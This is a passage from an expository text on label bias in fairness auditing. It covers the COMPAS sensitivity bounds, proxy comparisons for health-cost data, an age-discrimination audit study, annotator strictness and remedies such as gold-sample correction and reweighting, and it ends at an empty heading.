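Researchers can measure how misleading such a test is only when they know the right answers. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, created such a case with 30,000 photographs of faces, each with a mask marking the part of the image that a model should learn to outline. They shrank the masks for a chosen share of the women and left the men's masks alone. They then trained a model on the altered data and measured how much its outlines overlapped with the masks for each sex. The table gives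 the gap between the sexes in percentage points.

| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap measured on the altered masks | Gap measured on the original masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

An auditor with only the altered masks would have seen the gap shrink slightly while the true gap tripled. When half of the women's masks were too small, the model probably still outlined most women fairly well, so its outlines disagreed with the altered masks, whereas when three-quarters were too small, it probably learned to draw women's outlines too small as well, so its errors matched those in the masks. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". The altered masks overstated the gap in one case and understated it in the other, so the auditor could not have corrected the results by a fixed amount.

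### Comparing two proxies

A developer with two proxies can train a model on one and test it on the other, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and chronic conditions. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) show that what this comparison can reveal depends on whether the second proxy follows from the true outcome or precedes it.

Illness leads to medical bills and reoffending leads to arrests, so bills and arrests are proxies that follow from the outcome. Such a proxy is unbiased if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each proxy value, whatever their group:

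Y₂ ⊥ A | Y*

Here Y₂ is the second proxy, A is the group, and the symbols mean "Y₂ is independent of A, given Y*".

Other proxies precede the outcome and help to cause it, as missed payments early in a loan can lead to default. Such a proxy is unbiased if people with the same proxy value go on to have the outcome equally often in every group:

Y* ⊥ A | Y₂

Early missed payments would fail this condition if a bank gave one group more time to catch up, because people with the same early record would then default at different rates depending on their group.

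The table gives what a developer can conclude about a model's calibration across groups from a test on an unbiased second proxy.

| Second proxy | Model is calibrated on the proxy | Model is not calibrated on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the true outcome | Calibrated on the true outcome, if the proxy is informative enough | Not calibrated on the true outcome |
| Precedes the true outcome | Calibrated on the true outcome | Not calibrated on the true outcome, if the proxy is informative enough |

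Suppose that among people with the same score, 30% of one group and 20% of another are ill, and that a proxy detects one in ten ill people in both groups. The proxy will show illness in 3% of the first group and 2% of the second, a difference that a small sample could easily miss. If illness were equally common in both groups, the proxy rates would differ only by chance. Finding a difference with this kind of proxy is therefore more informative than finding none.

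These conclusions also require that a person's features affect the later of the two quantities only through the earlier one. This condition often fails in medical records. For instance, insurance affects whether a doctor diagnoses an illness, even among people who are equally ill.

Mhasawade and colleagues tested their reasoning on a synthetic version of the health-spending data, with 48,784 patient-years. They trained a model to predict costs without using race. At the 55th percentile of risk, the lower of the health system's two cut-offs, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A developer who trusted the cost label might try to fix this by adding race to the model. That equalised costs at this score, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions, a better measure of health need than cost, because the model now gave Black patients lower scores for the same illness.

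This result assumes that chronic conditions are an unbiased proxy for health, though if diagnoses were missed among Black patients, the true gap would be even wider than the measured one. The assumption matters more in other cases, because a disagreement between two proxies does not show which one is biased. Two proxies that agree may also share a bias, as costs and diagnoses can because both depend on seeing a doctor. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

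### How many missing cases would change the conclusion?

A developer without a trustworthy second proxy can still calculate how much label bias it would take to overturn a result. Fogliato and colleagues applied this method, called sensitivity analysis, to the dispute over COMPAS. The dispute began when the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Defendants with a medium or high score are counted as "flagged".

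| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 1,139 | 990 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 349 | 805 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 461 | 532 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 505 | 1,369 |

The false positive rate was 23% for White defendants and 45% for Black defendants, and the false negative rates were 48% and 28%, respectively. Critics replied that unequal error rates were to be expected because 39% of White defendants and 51% of Black defendants were arrested again.

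Fogliato and colleagues supposed that Black and White defendants really reoffended at the same rate and that the police had missed more of the White reoffenders. The hidden reoffenders would then make up about 12% of White defendants, or 294 people. The researchers assumed that nobody was falsely arrested, as in their recording-rate formula, and that the records included every Black reoffender.

Let α be the hidden reoffenders as a share of all White defendants. Let TN, FP, FN and TP be the shares of White defendants in the four rows of the table, from top to bottom. Then

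(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)

FN / (FN + TP + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α)

The bounds depend on how many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS had flagged. If 294 of the people counted as having no new offence were hidden reoffenders, that group would shrink from 1,488 to 1,194 and the number of reoffenders would rise from 966 to 1,260.

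| | COMPAS flagged all 294 | COMPAS flagged none of them |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 55 of 1,194 (5%) | 349 of 1,194 (29%) |
| True false negative rate | 461 of 1,260 (37%) | 755 of 1,260 (60%) |

Even at these extremes, the White false positive rate stays below the Black rate of 45%, and the White false negative rate stays above the Black rate of 28%. The error rates would therefore have differed even if both groups had reoffended at the same rate, so the critics' explanation is incomplete if the police missed this many White reoffenders.

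The true gaps might be wider than the recorded ones. The gap in false positive rates would be narrower only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates would be narrower only if it flagged more than 52%. Both cannot be true, so at least one gap must be as wide as the recorded one or wider. If COMPAS flagged 40% of the hidden reoffenders, the White false positive rate would be 19%, the White false negative rate would be 51%, and both gaps would be wider.

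A mistake in ProPublica's data affects this calculation. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the recorded error rates. If the mistake added the same proportion of reoffenders to each group, the corrected bounds would be about 8% to 28% for the false positive rate and 35% to 62% for the false negative rate. The comparison with Black defendants would lead to the same conclusion.

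The assumption about who is missing from the records is more doubtful. It requires the police to have missed 23% of White reoffenders (294 people) and no Black ones. The evidence on drug arrests supports a difference in that direction, though not necessarily of that size. For robbery and assault, however, police arrest a larger share of White offenders, so an analysis of those offences should also consider Black reoffenders missing from the records.

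Calibration was much more sensitive to hidden reoffenders than the error rates were. With arrest as the outcome, COMPAS passed the usual statistical tests of calibration between Black and White defendants. If 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, it could fail one of these tests, depending on their scores, and at 7% it would fail whatever their scores were. It would fail another test with just 20 hidden reoffenders, fewer than 1% of White defendants, if they all had a score of 8, where the two groups' rearrest rates already differed most. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could share a score, it took 30. So few people would not make COMPAS badly miscalibrated, but passing a test that they could reverse is weak evidence of calibration.

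The same method can also weaken a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it clearly overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. But if the records had missed just 6.9% of White reoffenders and no Black ones, the score could have been well calibrated for reoffending. In that case, adjusting it to match the arrest records might have introduced a bias.

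### Sensitivity analysis on other datasets

Fawkes and colleagues built software that calculates such bounds automatically for different fairness measures. The user draws a causal diagram of how the bias arises, sets a maximum share of labels that may be wrong and adds any other assumptions. The software then searches for the lowest and highest values of the chosen measure that fit the data and these assumptions. It needs each person's group, label and prediction, but not their other features.

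For COMPAS, the software reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived. Fawkes and colleagues then tried other assumptions, including that the police were equally likely to miss any reoffender of a given race, regardless of age or criminal record. Under that assumption, COMPAS would have flagged 52% of the hidden White reoffenders, the same share as among the recorded ones. The White false negative rate would be exactly 48%, and with 294 hidden reoffenders the false positive rate would be 16%.

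These answers look much more precise than the earlier ranges, but the precision comes entirely from the assumption, which is probably wrong. People who offend often are likely to have both higher scores and a greater risk of arrest. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security", and they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

They also trained three types of simple model on 14 benchmark datasets, making each model satisfy a fairness measure, and calculated how unfair the models could be if some labels were wrong. Even small amounts of bias could make the original result meaningless. Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, was the least fragile measure. It does not use the outcome, so it also cannot show whether the model flags the right people. Error rates were more fragile, and predictive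 parity, which requires flagged people in every group to have the outcome equally often, was the most fragile. Predictive parity is closely related to calibration, the property that defenders of COMPAS had emphasised.

Combining biases made the worst case more severe. On a dataset about income, Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. A model trained to have equal error rates could then have had the largest gap mathematically possible. These are worst cases, in which every error falls where it does the most damage, so they are better for judging how far to trust a test than for estimating how unfair a model is.

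### Changing only the applicant's age

When the label is a human decision, researchers can use an experiment called an audit study to measure its bias instead of assuming how large it is. They send decision-makers cases that differ only in the group a person appears to belong to.

*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, uses data from an earlier audit study of age discrimination. Researchers in that study sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. They gave the applicants comparable skills and experience but ages of about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the youngest applicants and 14% of the rest. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable by design, the gap measures the employers' bias.

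Sariola and colleagues then imagined a company that trains a model on these decisions and tries to make it fair by a common method, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. To test the result, the researchers needed labels without the age bias, so they estimated how much being young had helped each kind of applicant. They then changed some young applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two rates were equal. In the full dataset this would take about 408 changes in each group, or 2% of all labels.

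The table gives the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model favours younger applicants.

| Model and data | Tested on the original labels | Tested on the repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −3.1 | +4.2 |
| Random forest, with employers' age bias doubled | −3.8 | +13.3 |
| Random forest, with Spanish far more common among the young | −8 | +14.5 |
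| Neural network, with Spanish far more common among the young | −11 | +27 |

Using the original labels, the company would have concluded each time that its model slightly favoured older applicants, but the repaired labels suggest that it favoured younger ones. With the data as collected, the neural network favoured the young by 9.5 points on the repaired labels. For the rows about Spanish, the researchers resampled the applicants until 90% of the young and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, to imitate ordinary hiring data, in which age is correlated with other things that employers value.

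The five-point gap in callbacks is stronger evidence than the figures in the table. An audit study shows how many callbacks older applicants lost as a group, but not which applicants lost them, so the repaired labels are partly guesswork. The published procedure also changes the rejection labels of the older applicants who would have gained least from being younger, which seems backwards and may be a misprint. The models predicted callbacks only a little better than chance, with an AUC of just under 0.6.

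A callback is itself a proxy, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the applicants would have done the job. Employers who treated every age alike could still be poor judges of ability. Audit studies also work only for labels that come from someone's judgement of a case. Researchers can invent job applicants for employers to assess, but they can't test arrests this way because an invented defendant can't be arrested.

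### Measuring how strict annotators are

A company that pays annotators can check their work against a gold sample. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Facebook team approached this for annotators who decide whether posts break a rule against bullying. An expert in the rule labels some of the same posts, and the team treats the expert's answers as correct.

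Comparing annotators' error rates for posts by different groups can miss bias, because easy posts have a large effect on those rates. If members of one group often write "Happy birthday!", annotators will rightly leave those posts up, and the group's false positive rate will fall even if the annotators treat its borderline posts harshly.

Bakalar and colleagues therefore use signal detection theory, a model from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". It assumes that each post gives the annotator an impression of some strength, and that the annotator reports the post if the impression exceeds a threshold t. For harmless posts, the impressions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bullying posts, they follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d′. The two error rates are enough to calculate both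 quantities:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into the point below which that share lies. If q is the share of a group's posts that are bullying, a post exactly at the annotator's threshold has this probability of being bullying:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + c), where c = ((1 − q) / q) · exp(−t·d′ + d′²/2)

The number c is the relative weight of the two kinds of error. If c is 4, the annotator acts as though missing one bullying post were as bad as wrongly removing four harmless ones.

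Suppose that 10% of Group 1's posts and 20% of Group 2's are bullying, and that in both groups annotators wrongly report 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of bullying posts. Although the error rates are equal, they imply that annotators report a post from Group 1 once it has a 23% chance of being bullying, but a post from Group 2 only once it has a 40% chance. This means they treat missing a bullying post as 3.3 times as bad as reporting a harmless one in Group 1, but only 1.5 times as bad in Group 2. If the company thinks a mistake is equally bad in either group, the annotators are too strict with Group 1 or too lenient with Group 2.

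The gold sample has to be fairly large. In 1,000 posts from Group 1, about 100 would be bullying, so the estimated false negative rate of 20% could be off by about eight percentage points either way. That error alone would put the implied threshold between 18% and 27%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 40% but not from 25%.

The bell curves may also describe the posts poorly. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts that fall into three types (obviously harmless, obviously bullying and ambiguous), for which the method gives wrong answers. The method can also miss carelessness, because annotators who rush through one group's posts make more mistakes of both kinds, which lowers d′ but need not change the cost ratio. A low d′ could equally mean that the posts are hard to judge. The paper reports no results from using the method on Facebook's own annotators.

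The comparison also cannot reveal a prejudice that the expert shares with the annotators. Because the expert applies the company's rule as written, the comparison cannot show whether the rule is unfair to one group.

### Searching the labels for mistakes

Parikh and colleagues tried to find label bias without a gold sample, second proxy or experiment. They split the images into fifths and predicted the masks for each fifth with a model trained on the other four. They then counted the places where a confident prediction differed from the mask.

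For men's photographs, the suspected error rate stayed at about 3%. For women's, it rose from 3.1% when all the masks were accurate to 9.3% when the researchers had shrunk a quarter of them and 15.0% when they had shrunk half. The method also correctly indicated that the women's masks were too small. But both signals weakened when the researchers shrank every woman's mask, because the model had no accurate masks of women to learn from and so learned to reproduce the error.

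On real data, a high rate of disagreement can have other causes. In a set of skin photographs with no errors added, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have outlined the marks on darker skin less accurately, or those images may have been harder for the model.

The method works when a group has enough accurate labels for the inaccurate ones to stand out. Arrest records may not meet that condition, because they don't distinguish an offence the police never discovered from no offence. ProPublica's counts are consistent with a lower rate of reoffending among White defendants, but they are just as consistent with equal rates and more missed White reoffenders. More data from the same courts would not show which explanation is right without outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about their own offending. Even with that evidence,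 a court setting bail would have to decide whether something like marijuana possession should count as reoffending.

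## What can be done when only a biased proxy is available?

The best remedy for a biased label is usually a better label, such as the count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used in place of costs. Developers often can't get a better label for the whole dataset. The remedies available when they can't differ mainly in what the developer has to know or assume about the true outcome.

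### A small sample of true outcomes

A gold sample that is too small to train a model can still correct the proxy labels in a much larger dataset. Suppose a hospital has records for 20,000 patients in each of two groups, and the records show that 27% of Group 1 and 18% of Group 2 need extra care. Doctors then examine 500 randomly chosen patients from each group. In Group 2 they find 150 who need care, and the records show only 90 of them. The hospital adds the shortfall to the rate in the full records:

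corrected rate = rate in all records + (true cases − recorded cases) / size of gold sample

This gives 18% + (150 − 90) / 500 = 30% for Group 2. If the doctors also find 150 cases in Group 1, and the records include 135 of them, Group 1's corrected rate is 27% + (150 − 135) / 500 = 30%.

The gold sample alone would also give 30% for both groups (150 of 500), but with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The correction reduces this margin to 1.6 points for Group 1 and 2.9 for Group 2, because the sample is needed only to estimate what the records missed. The correction is less precise for Group 2 because its records are worse. To match this precision without the records, doctors would have to examine about 3,100 patients in Group 1 and 960 in Group 2. When a model's predictions replace the hospital's records, statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

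A developer can use the same idea to train a model. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the corrected version is

average loss on all proxy labels + average of (loss on true label − loss on proxy label) in the gold sample

On average, the second part cancels the error the proxies introduce. But a gold sample large enough to correct two group averages may be too small to correct a detailed model. If the hospital split its 500 Group 2 patients into ten equal age bands, the margin for each band would be about 9 points.

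The patients in the gold sample also have to be selected at random. If the hospital offers free examinations and the people who avoid doctors decline, the sample will miss the same people the records miss.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, suggests another use for a small gold sample. A developer can train several models on the proxy, each with different features, and use the gold sample to see which best predicts the true outcome.

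### Modelling how cases go missing

Sometimes other researchers have already measured how often records miss cases. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, used such figures to predict diabetes from diagnoses. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

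Their model gives each person an unobserved level of severity, which depends partly on the person's features. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but get a diagnosis only if it is above a higher threshold, and that threshold is higher for people without insurance. Apart from a small allowance for personal habits such as avoiding doctors, the model implies that

log-odds of diagnosis = log-odds of diabetes − t

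The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The published figures imply that t is about 0.38 for people without insurance and 0.21 for people with it. If an uninsured person and an insured person each have a 10% chance of a diagnosis, their chances of having diabetes are therefore about 14% and 12%, respectively.

Mikhaeil and colleagues could check their predictions because their data, from a national health survey, included blood sugar measurements as well as diagnoses. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes with or without insurance status as an input, and including it made the predictions worse. The measurement model's probabilities closely matched those of a model trained on the blood sugar results. The measurement model raised the share of people classified correctly only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the benefit is mainly in the probabilities.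 The published figures came from the same national survey, so they probably suited these data better than outside figures usually would.

The model also needs an assumption about which cases go undiagnosed. A threshold implies that doctors miss a smaller share of cases among people at high risk. If an uninsured person has a 41% chance of a diagnosis, the threshold model gives a 50% chance of diabetes. Dividing by a constant recording rate of 71% gives 58% instead, and we cannot tell from diagnoses alone which estimate is right.

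This problem is much worse for crime. In a simulation, Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that

arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour + random variation

behaviour = β × policing + other influences

Here "policing" is the level of enforcement in a person's neighbourhood. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that arrests rise with policing by α + βγ. Arrest records are enough to estimate this total but not its two parts. If the total is 0.48 and γ is 0.4, α could be 0.4 and β 0.2, meaning behaviour differs little between neighbourhoods, or α could be 0.2 and β 0.7, meaning it differs a lot.

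When the researchers supplied nearly correct values of β and γ, their model predicted behaviour about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. With a wrong value of β, it systematically overestimated or underestimated offending depending on how heavily police patrolled the neighbourhood. They think nobody can reliably measure β in real life, so any prediction of crime from arrests depends on prior beliefs about crime. A developer who is unsure of a value can give the model a range instead, and the predictions will reflect that uncertainty.

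### Assuming a pattern in the errors

A developer with no outside figures can assume that the errors follow a particular pattern. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels already satisfy a chosen measure of fairness, such as equal rates of positive labels in every group. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. It follows that

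P(true label = y | x) ∝ P(recorded label = y | x) · exp(λ · c(x, y))

The function c expresses the fairness measure, λ sets the size of the correction, and ∝ means "is proportional to". When the measure is equal rates, the formula gives more weight to positive labels in the group that has too few of them and less weight to that group's negative labels. The developer trains a model, measures the remaining gap between the groups, adjusts λ, and repeats until the gap closes. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right λ, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a slightly different mix of people. They also point out that the method leaves every label unchanged, which matters because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

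They tested the method on images of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% for a model trained on the correct labels. But the researchers had supplied the true proportion of 2s (10%), and developers with a biased proxy seldom know the true rate.

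Their results on standard fairness datasets are harder to interpret. On the COMPAS data, reweighting for equal rates almost removed the gap between groups but raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. That error rate measures disagreement with arrest records, so it cannot show whether the model became better or worse at predicting reoffending.

Reweighting can also equalise two groups at the wrong level. In the hospital example, it would give both groups the same rate, somewhere between 18% and 27%, although the true rate is 30%. The method cannot detect cases that are missing from both groups. It also removes any real difference between the groups.

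Another approach replaces the fairness assumption with an estimate of each group's error rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, correct both the training loss and the fairness constraint for errors that are more common in one group. If the records contain no false cases and miss a share γ of the true ones, a standard correction to the loss is

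loss for a recorded case = [loss(1) − γ · loss(0)] / (1 − γ)

loss for anyone else = loss(0)

Here loss(1) is the usual penalty if the correct label is 1, and loss(0) is the penalty if it is 0. In Group 2, where γ is 0.4, each recorded case counts as 1.67 cases and cancels 0.67 of a non-case. So in every 100 people, the 18 recorded cases count as 30 and the other 82 people count as 70.

If the developer wrongly sets γ to 0.2, the corrected rate is only 22.5%. The correction can also be right for a group on average but wrong for nearly all its members. In the earlier insurance example, the records capture 90% of cases among Group 2's insured members and 40% among its uninsured members, so they show 27% of the insured and 12% of the uninsured as needing care. Dividing both figures by the group's average recording rate of 60% gives 45% and 20%, although the true rate is 30% for both.

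An algorithm can also try to find and correct wrong labels. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested six such methods on standard datasets after adding errors that depended on group membership. The method that restored the most original labels produced models hardly better than those trained on the damaged data. Another method kept the gap between groups very small but made the predictions less accurate. A third, which relabelled an example only when two very different models agreed, gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. The researchers chose many of the "groups" arbitrarily from datasets unrelated to discrimination, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But their results suggest that the share of labels restored is a poor guide to whether a model will be fair.

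### Leaving features out

A developer who has no gold sample and no credible estimate of the errors can still give the model less information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two models trained on the same proxy Y. The full model uses the features X and Z, and the short model uses only X. The difference between their mean squared errors in predicting the true outcome Y* is

error(full) − error(short) = G − 2 · E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

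G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]

Ŷ is the full model's prediction, and G, which is never negative, is the amount by which Z improves predictions of the proxy. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same X, those with a higher Ŷ are more likely to have the true outcome. Adding Z helps only if the average covariance is greater than half of G. If the covariance is zero or negative, the short model is at least as good.

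A simpler rule applies when Z is a single feature and the full model's prediction is linear in Z. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The developer can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data but usually has to rely on judgement for the correlation with the true outcome.

The earlier comparison of two people with the same arrest record, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood, can meet this condition. Past arrests are a collider, a variable with two causes (here, offending and local policing). Once a model includes past arrests, heavy policing can predict less offending but more arrests. If people in heavily policed areas do offend much more often, that difference can outweigh the collider's effect and make neighbourhood useful again.

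The invented figures below are for people with identical arrest records, half of whom live in each kind of area.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 40% | 50% |
| Are arrested again | 36% | 20% |
| Full model's prediction | 36% | 20% |
| Short model's prediction | 28% | 28% |

The full model predicts rearrest perfectly, but its estimates of reoffending are too low by 4 and 30 percentage points. The short model's estimates are also too low, by 12 and 22 points, but their average squared error is smaller (314 against 458). The full model also rates the people less likely to reoffend as more dangerous, a mistake the short model avoids.

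Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their reasoning on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Both models predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the full model also knew whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The county had no record of who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it with

log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age / 100 + past arrests / 2 + ρ · Z

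where Z is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise. If ρ is −1, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 21% chance of reoffending after an arrest in a heavily policed area and a 43% chance after one elsewhere. The short model ranked people more accurately when ρ was negative, and the full model did so when ρ was sufficiently positive. The study therefore shows a developer what to ask about neighbourhood, but it cannot show whether this county should leave it out.

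The second case study used the synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health data. The full model predicted medical costs from 150 features, while the short model used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past costs. The researchers checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the short model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, than the full model did. This is better evidence than the crime study because the researchers did not have to invent the relationship between the features and health need. But the full model used race, which the commercial score did not, so removing race may account for some of the improvement.

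Leaving out a feature is usually a second-best remedy. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' crime simulation, the measurement model with nearly correct values beat both the full and short models, whose errors still varied with neighbourhood. If a proxy is just the true outcome plus random error that is independent of everything else, more information generally helps.

### Gender in application files

Removing one feature helps little when a model reads free text, because clues to a person's gender may be scattered throughout the text. Isley and colleagues studied this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then created biased versions by adding a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracting a similar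 amount from each woman's, for values of b from 0 to 2.5.

In one study, researchers used a commercial language model to turn each application's CV, essays, letters and transcripts into an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers. They then trained a model to predict the biased scores from the embeddings and a few structured details, without a gender column. But given the embeddings for one man and one woman, a model could still tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

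To measure the resulting bias, the researchers had a language model rewrite each application in a male and a female version, with different names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. The bias is the average difference between the two versions' predicted scores:

bias = bias₀ + 2b · [π(male version) − π(female version)]

Here bias₀ is the bias of a model trained on the original scores, and π is the probability, estimated from the embedding, that the applicant is a man. The difference in π averaged 0.912, so the model reproduced about 91% of the gap the researchers had added between men and women. When b was 1, the male version of an application scored about 1.2 points higher than the female version (−0.67 + 2 × 0.912). When the researchers admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero at the highest b, and the average true score of those admitted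 fell too.

The formula assumes that the added bias depends only on gender. Bias₀ was −0.67, so the model favoured women even when it learned from the original scores. Isley and colleagues attribute this to something relevant that was more common among women and that the embeddings failed to capture, so the model used gender as a substitute for it. This bias disappeared when they gave a model more information about the applicants' academic records and experience. They suggest that a similar omission, rather than prejudiced hiring decisions, could explain the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool.

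Three common remedies had serious weaknesses:

- Removing all information about gender from the embedding forces the programme to admit men and women in proportion to their applications. If the women are better qualified on average, this penalises them. It might also count as illegal gender balancing.
- Redaction replaces words such as "he" and "she" with neutral ones before making the embedding. A model could still tell the man from the woman 81% of the time.
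- Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removes the measured difference by design. But the original model's preference for women had compensated for missing information, so removing it led to the admission of fewer women and a less academically prepared class.

Isley and colleagues instead built their model from 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant. Of these, 335 were about academic history, 39 about the letters, 14 about the essays and 8 about work experience. Language models scored every application on each item, and people reviewed the discrepancies.

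Models trained on these rubric items showed almost no bias at any value of b. Of all the methods tested, they also produced the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. The embedding models predicted the biased scores better but the true scores worse, which is consistent with the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. If the rubric contains nearly everything that the officers consider, the embedding adds little information about an applicant's merit but a lot about gender.

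The test favoured the rubric in two ways. First, officers' scores served as the truth, and officers also helped write the rubric, so any prejudice they share would affect both. Second, the added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric excludes, but real prejudice may be tied to criteria the rubric includes. If women more often do public service and biased officers mark women down, the model may learn to give public service too little weight, which would hurt qualified women. The proportion of women admitted was stable in the experiment, but Isley and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias is harder to remove.

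A good rubric also takes considerable time and expertise to build. Because it leaves out group membership, it cannot support affirmative action or medical predictions where membership is relevant.

### Fairness constraints on a biased label

Developers often respond to bias by requiring a model to satisfy a fairness measure. If the measure uses the proxy, the model can satisfy it and still work poorly for people whose cases are missing from the records. Suppose that two groups each have 150 ill people, and the records show all 150 in Group 1 but 75 in Group 2. A hospital requires its model to flag 80% of recorded cases in each group, so it flags 120 people in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2. If the model also flags 15 of the 75 unrecorded cases, it finds 80% of the ill people in Group 1 but 50% in Group 2.

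A constraint can also make decisions worse. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model so that Black and White patients with the same score had equal costs, the gap in chronic conditions between the two groups widened.

Requiring equal selection rates across groups does not use the label, but it can still be wrong. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 places, and 20 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Giving 25 places to each group would admit at least five unqualified men and turn away at least five qualified women. Biased records that show 20 qualified people in each group would make this equal split look justified.

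In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with different kinds of bias and tried to correct the decisions by giving each group its own cut-off. This worked for several kinds of bias but not when the target was mismeasured.

Selecting the same share of each group can correct for a biased proxy in one case, where the groups have the same distribution of true outcomes and the bias leaves the order within each group unchanged. Suppose a manager takes ten points off the rating of every worker in Group 2, and the two groups would otherwise have had the same distribution of ratings. A single cut-off would favour Group 1, but choosing the top 20% of each group would select the same people as the unbiased ratings would. The company would not need to know the size of the deduction. The method also works if the records miss the same share of every kind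 of case in a group, because that lowers every predicted risk in the group by the same proportion. It fails if the manager deducts more from some members of Group 2, such as part-time workers, than from others.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) proves that requiring equal selection rates on biased data can recover the best possible classifier. This holds for certain amounts of bias if that classifier would already select both groups equally often and nobody's probability of the outcome falls within a range around 50%. The last condition is hard to meet, because models often have to judge people whose outcomes are uncertain.

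Some researchers are more optimistic. *How to be fair?* (2024) notes that if a fair world would satisfy a constraint, an accurate model of that world would too, so fairness and accuracy need not conflict. It also works out which datasets could have come from a world with equal rates through label bias, and finds that one of its two example datasets probably did not. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* argues that any constraint linking the decisions about two groups can benefit the group that biased data has harmed, and can sometimes also raise the decision-maker's profit. That is a reasonable argument for a constraint when outside evidence shows which group the labels disadvantage. Without that evidence, as with Black defendants and arrests for different offences, a constraint could push the decisions in the wrong direction.

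### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the developer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-sample correction | True outcomes for a random sample of each group | The sample misses the same people as the records, or is too small for detailed corrections |
| Measurement model | Outside figures on missed cases, and a realistic account of which cases go missing | Wrong figures bias the predictions, and the proxy data cannot reveal the mistake |
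| Reweighting | True labels that satisfy the chosen fairness measure | It removes real differences, or equalises the groups at the wrong level |
| Noise-corrected loss | Each group's error rates | The rates are wrong, or vary within a group |
| Automatic relabelling | Enough correct labels for the wrong ones to stand out | It restores many labels without making the model fairer |
| Leaving out a feature | Good reason to think the feature misleads about the true outcome | It discards useful information, and the remaining predictions may still be biased |
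| Rubric features | Experts who can list what is relevant | Biased labels distort the weight of each item |
| Equal selection rates | Groups that are truly alike, and bias that preserves the order within each | It penalises the group with greater need or merit |

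## When is a flawed proxy defensible?

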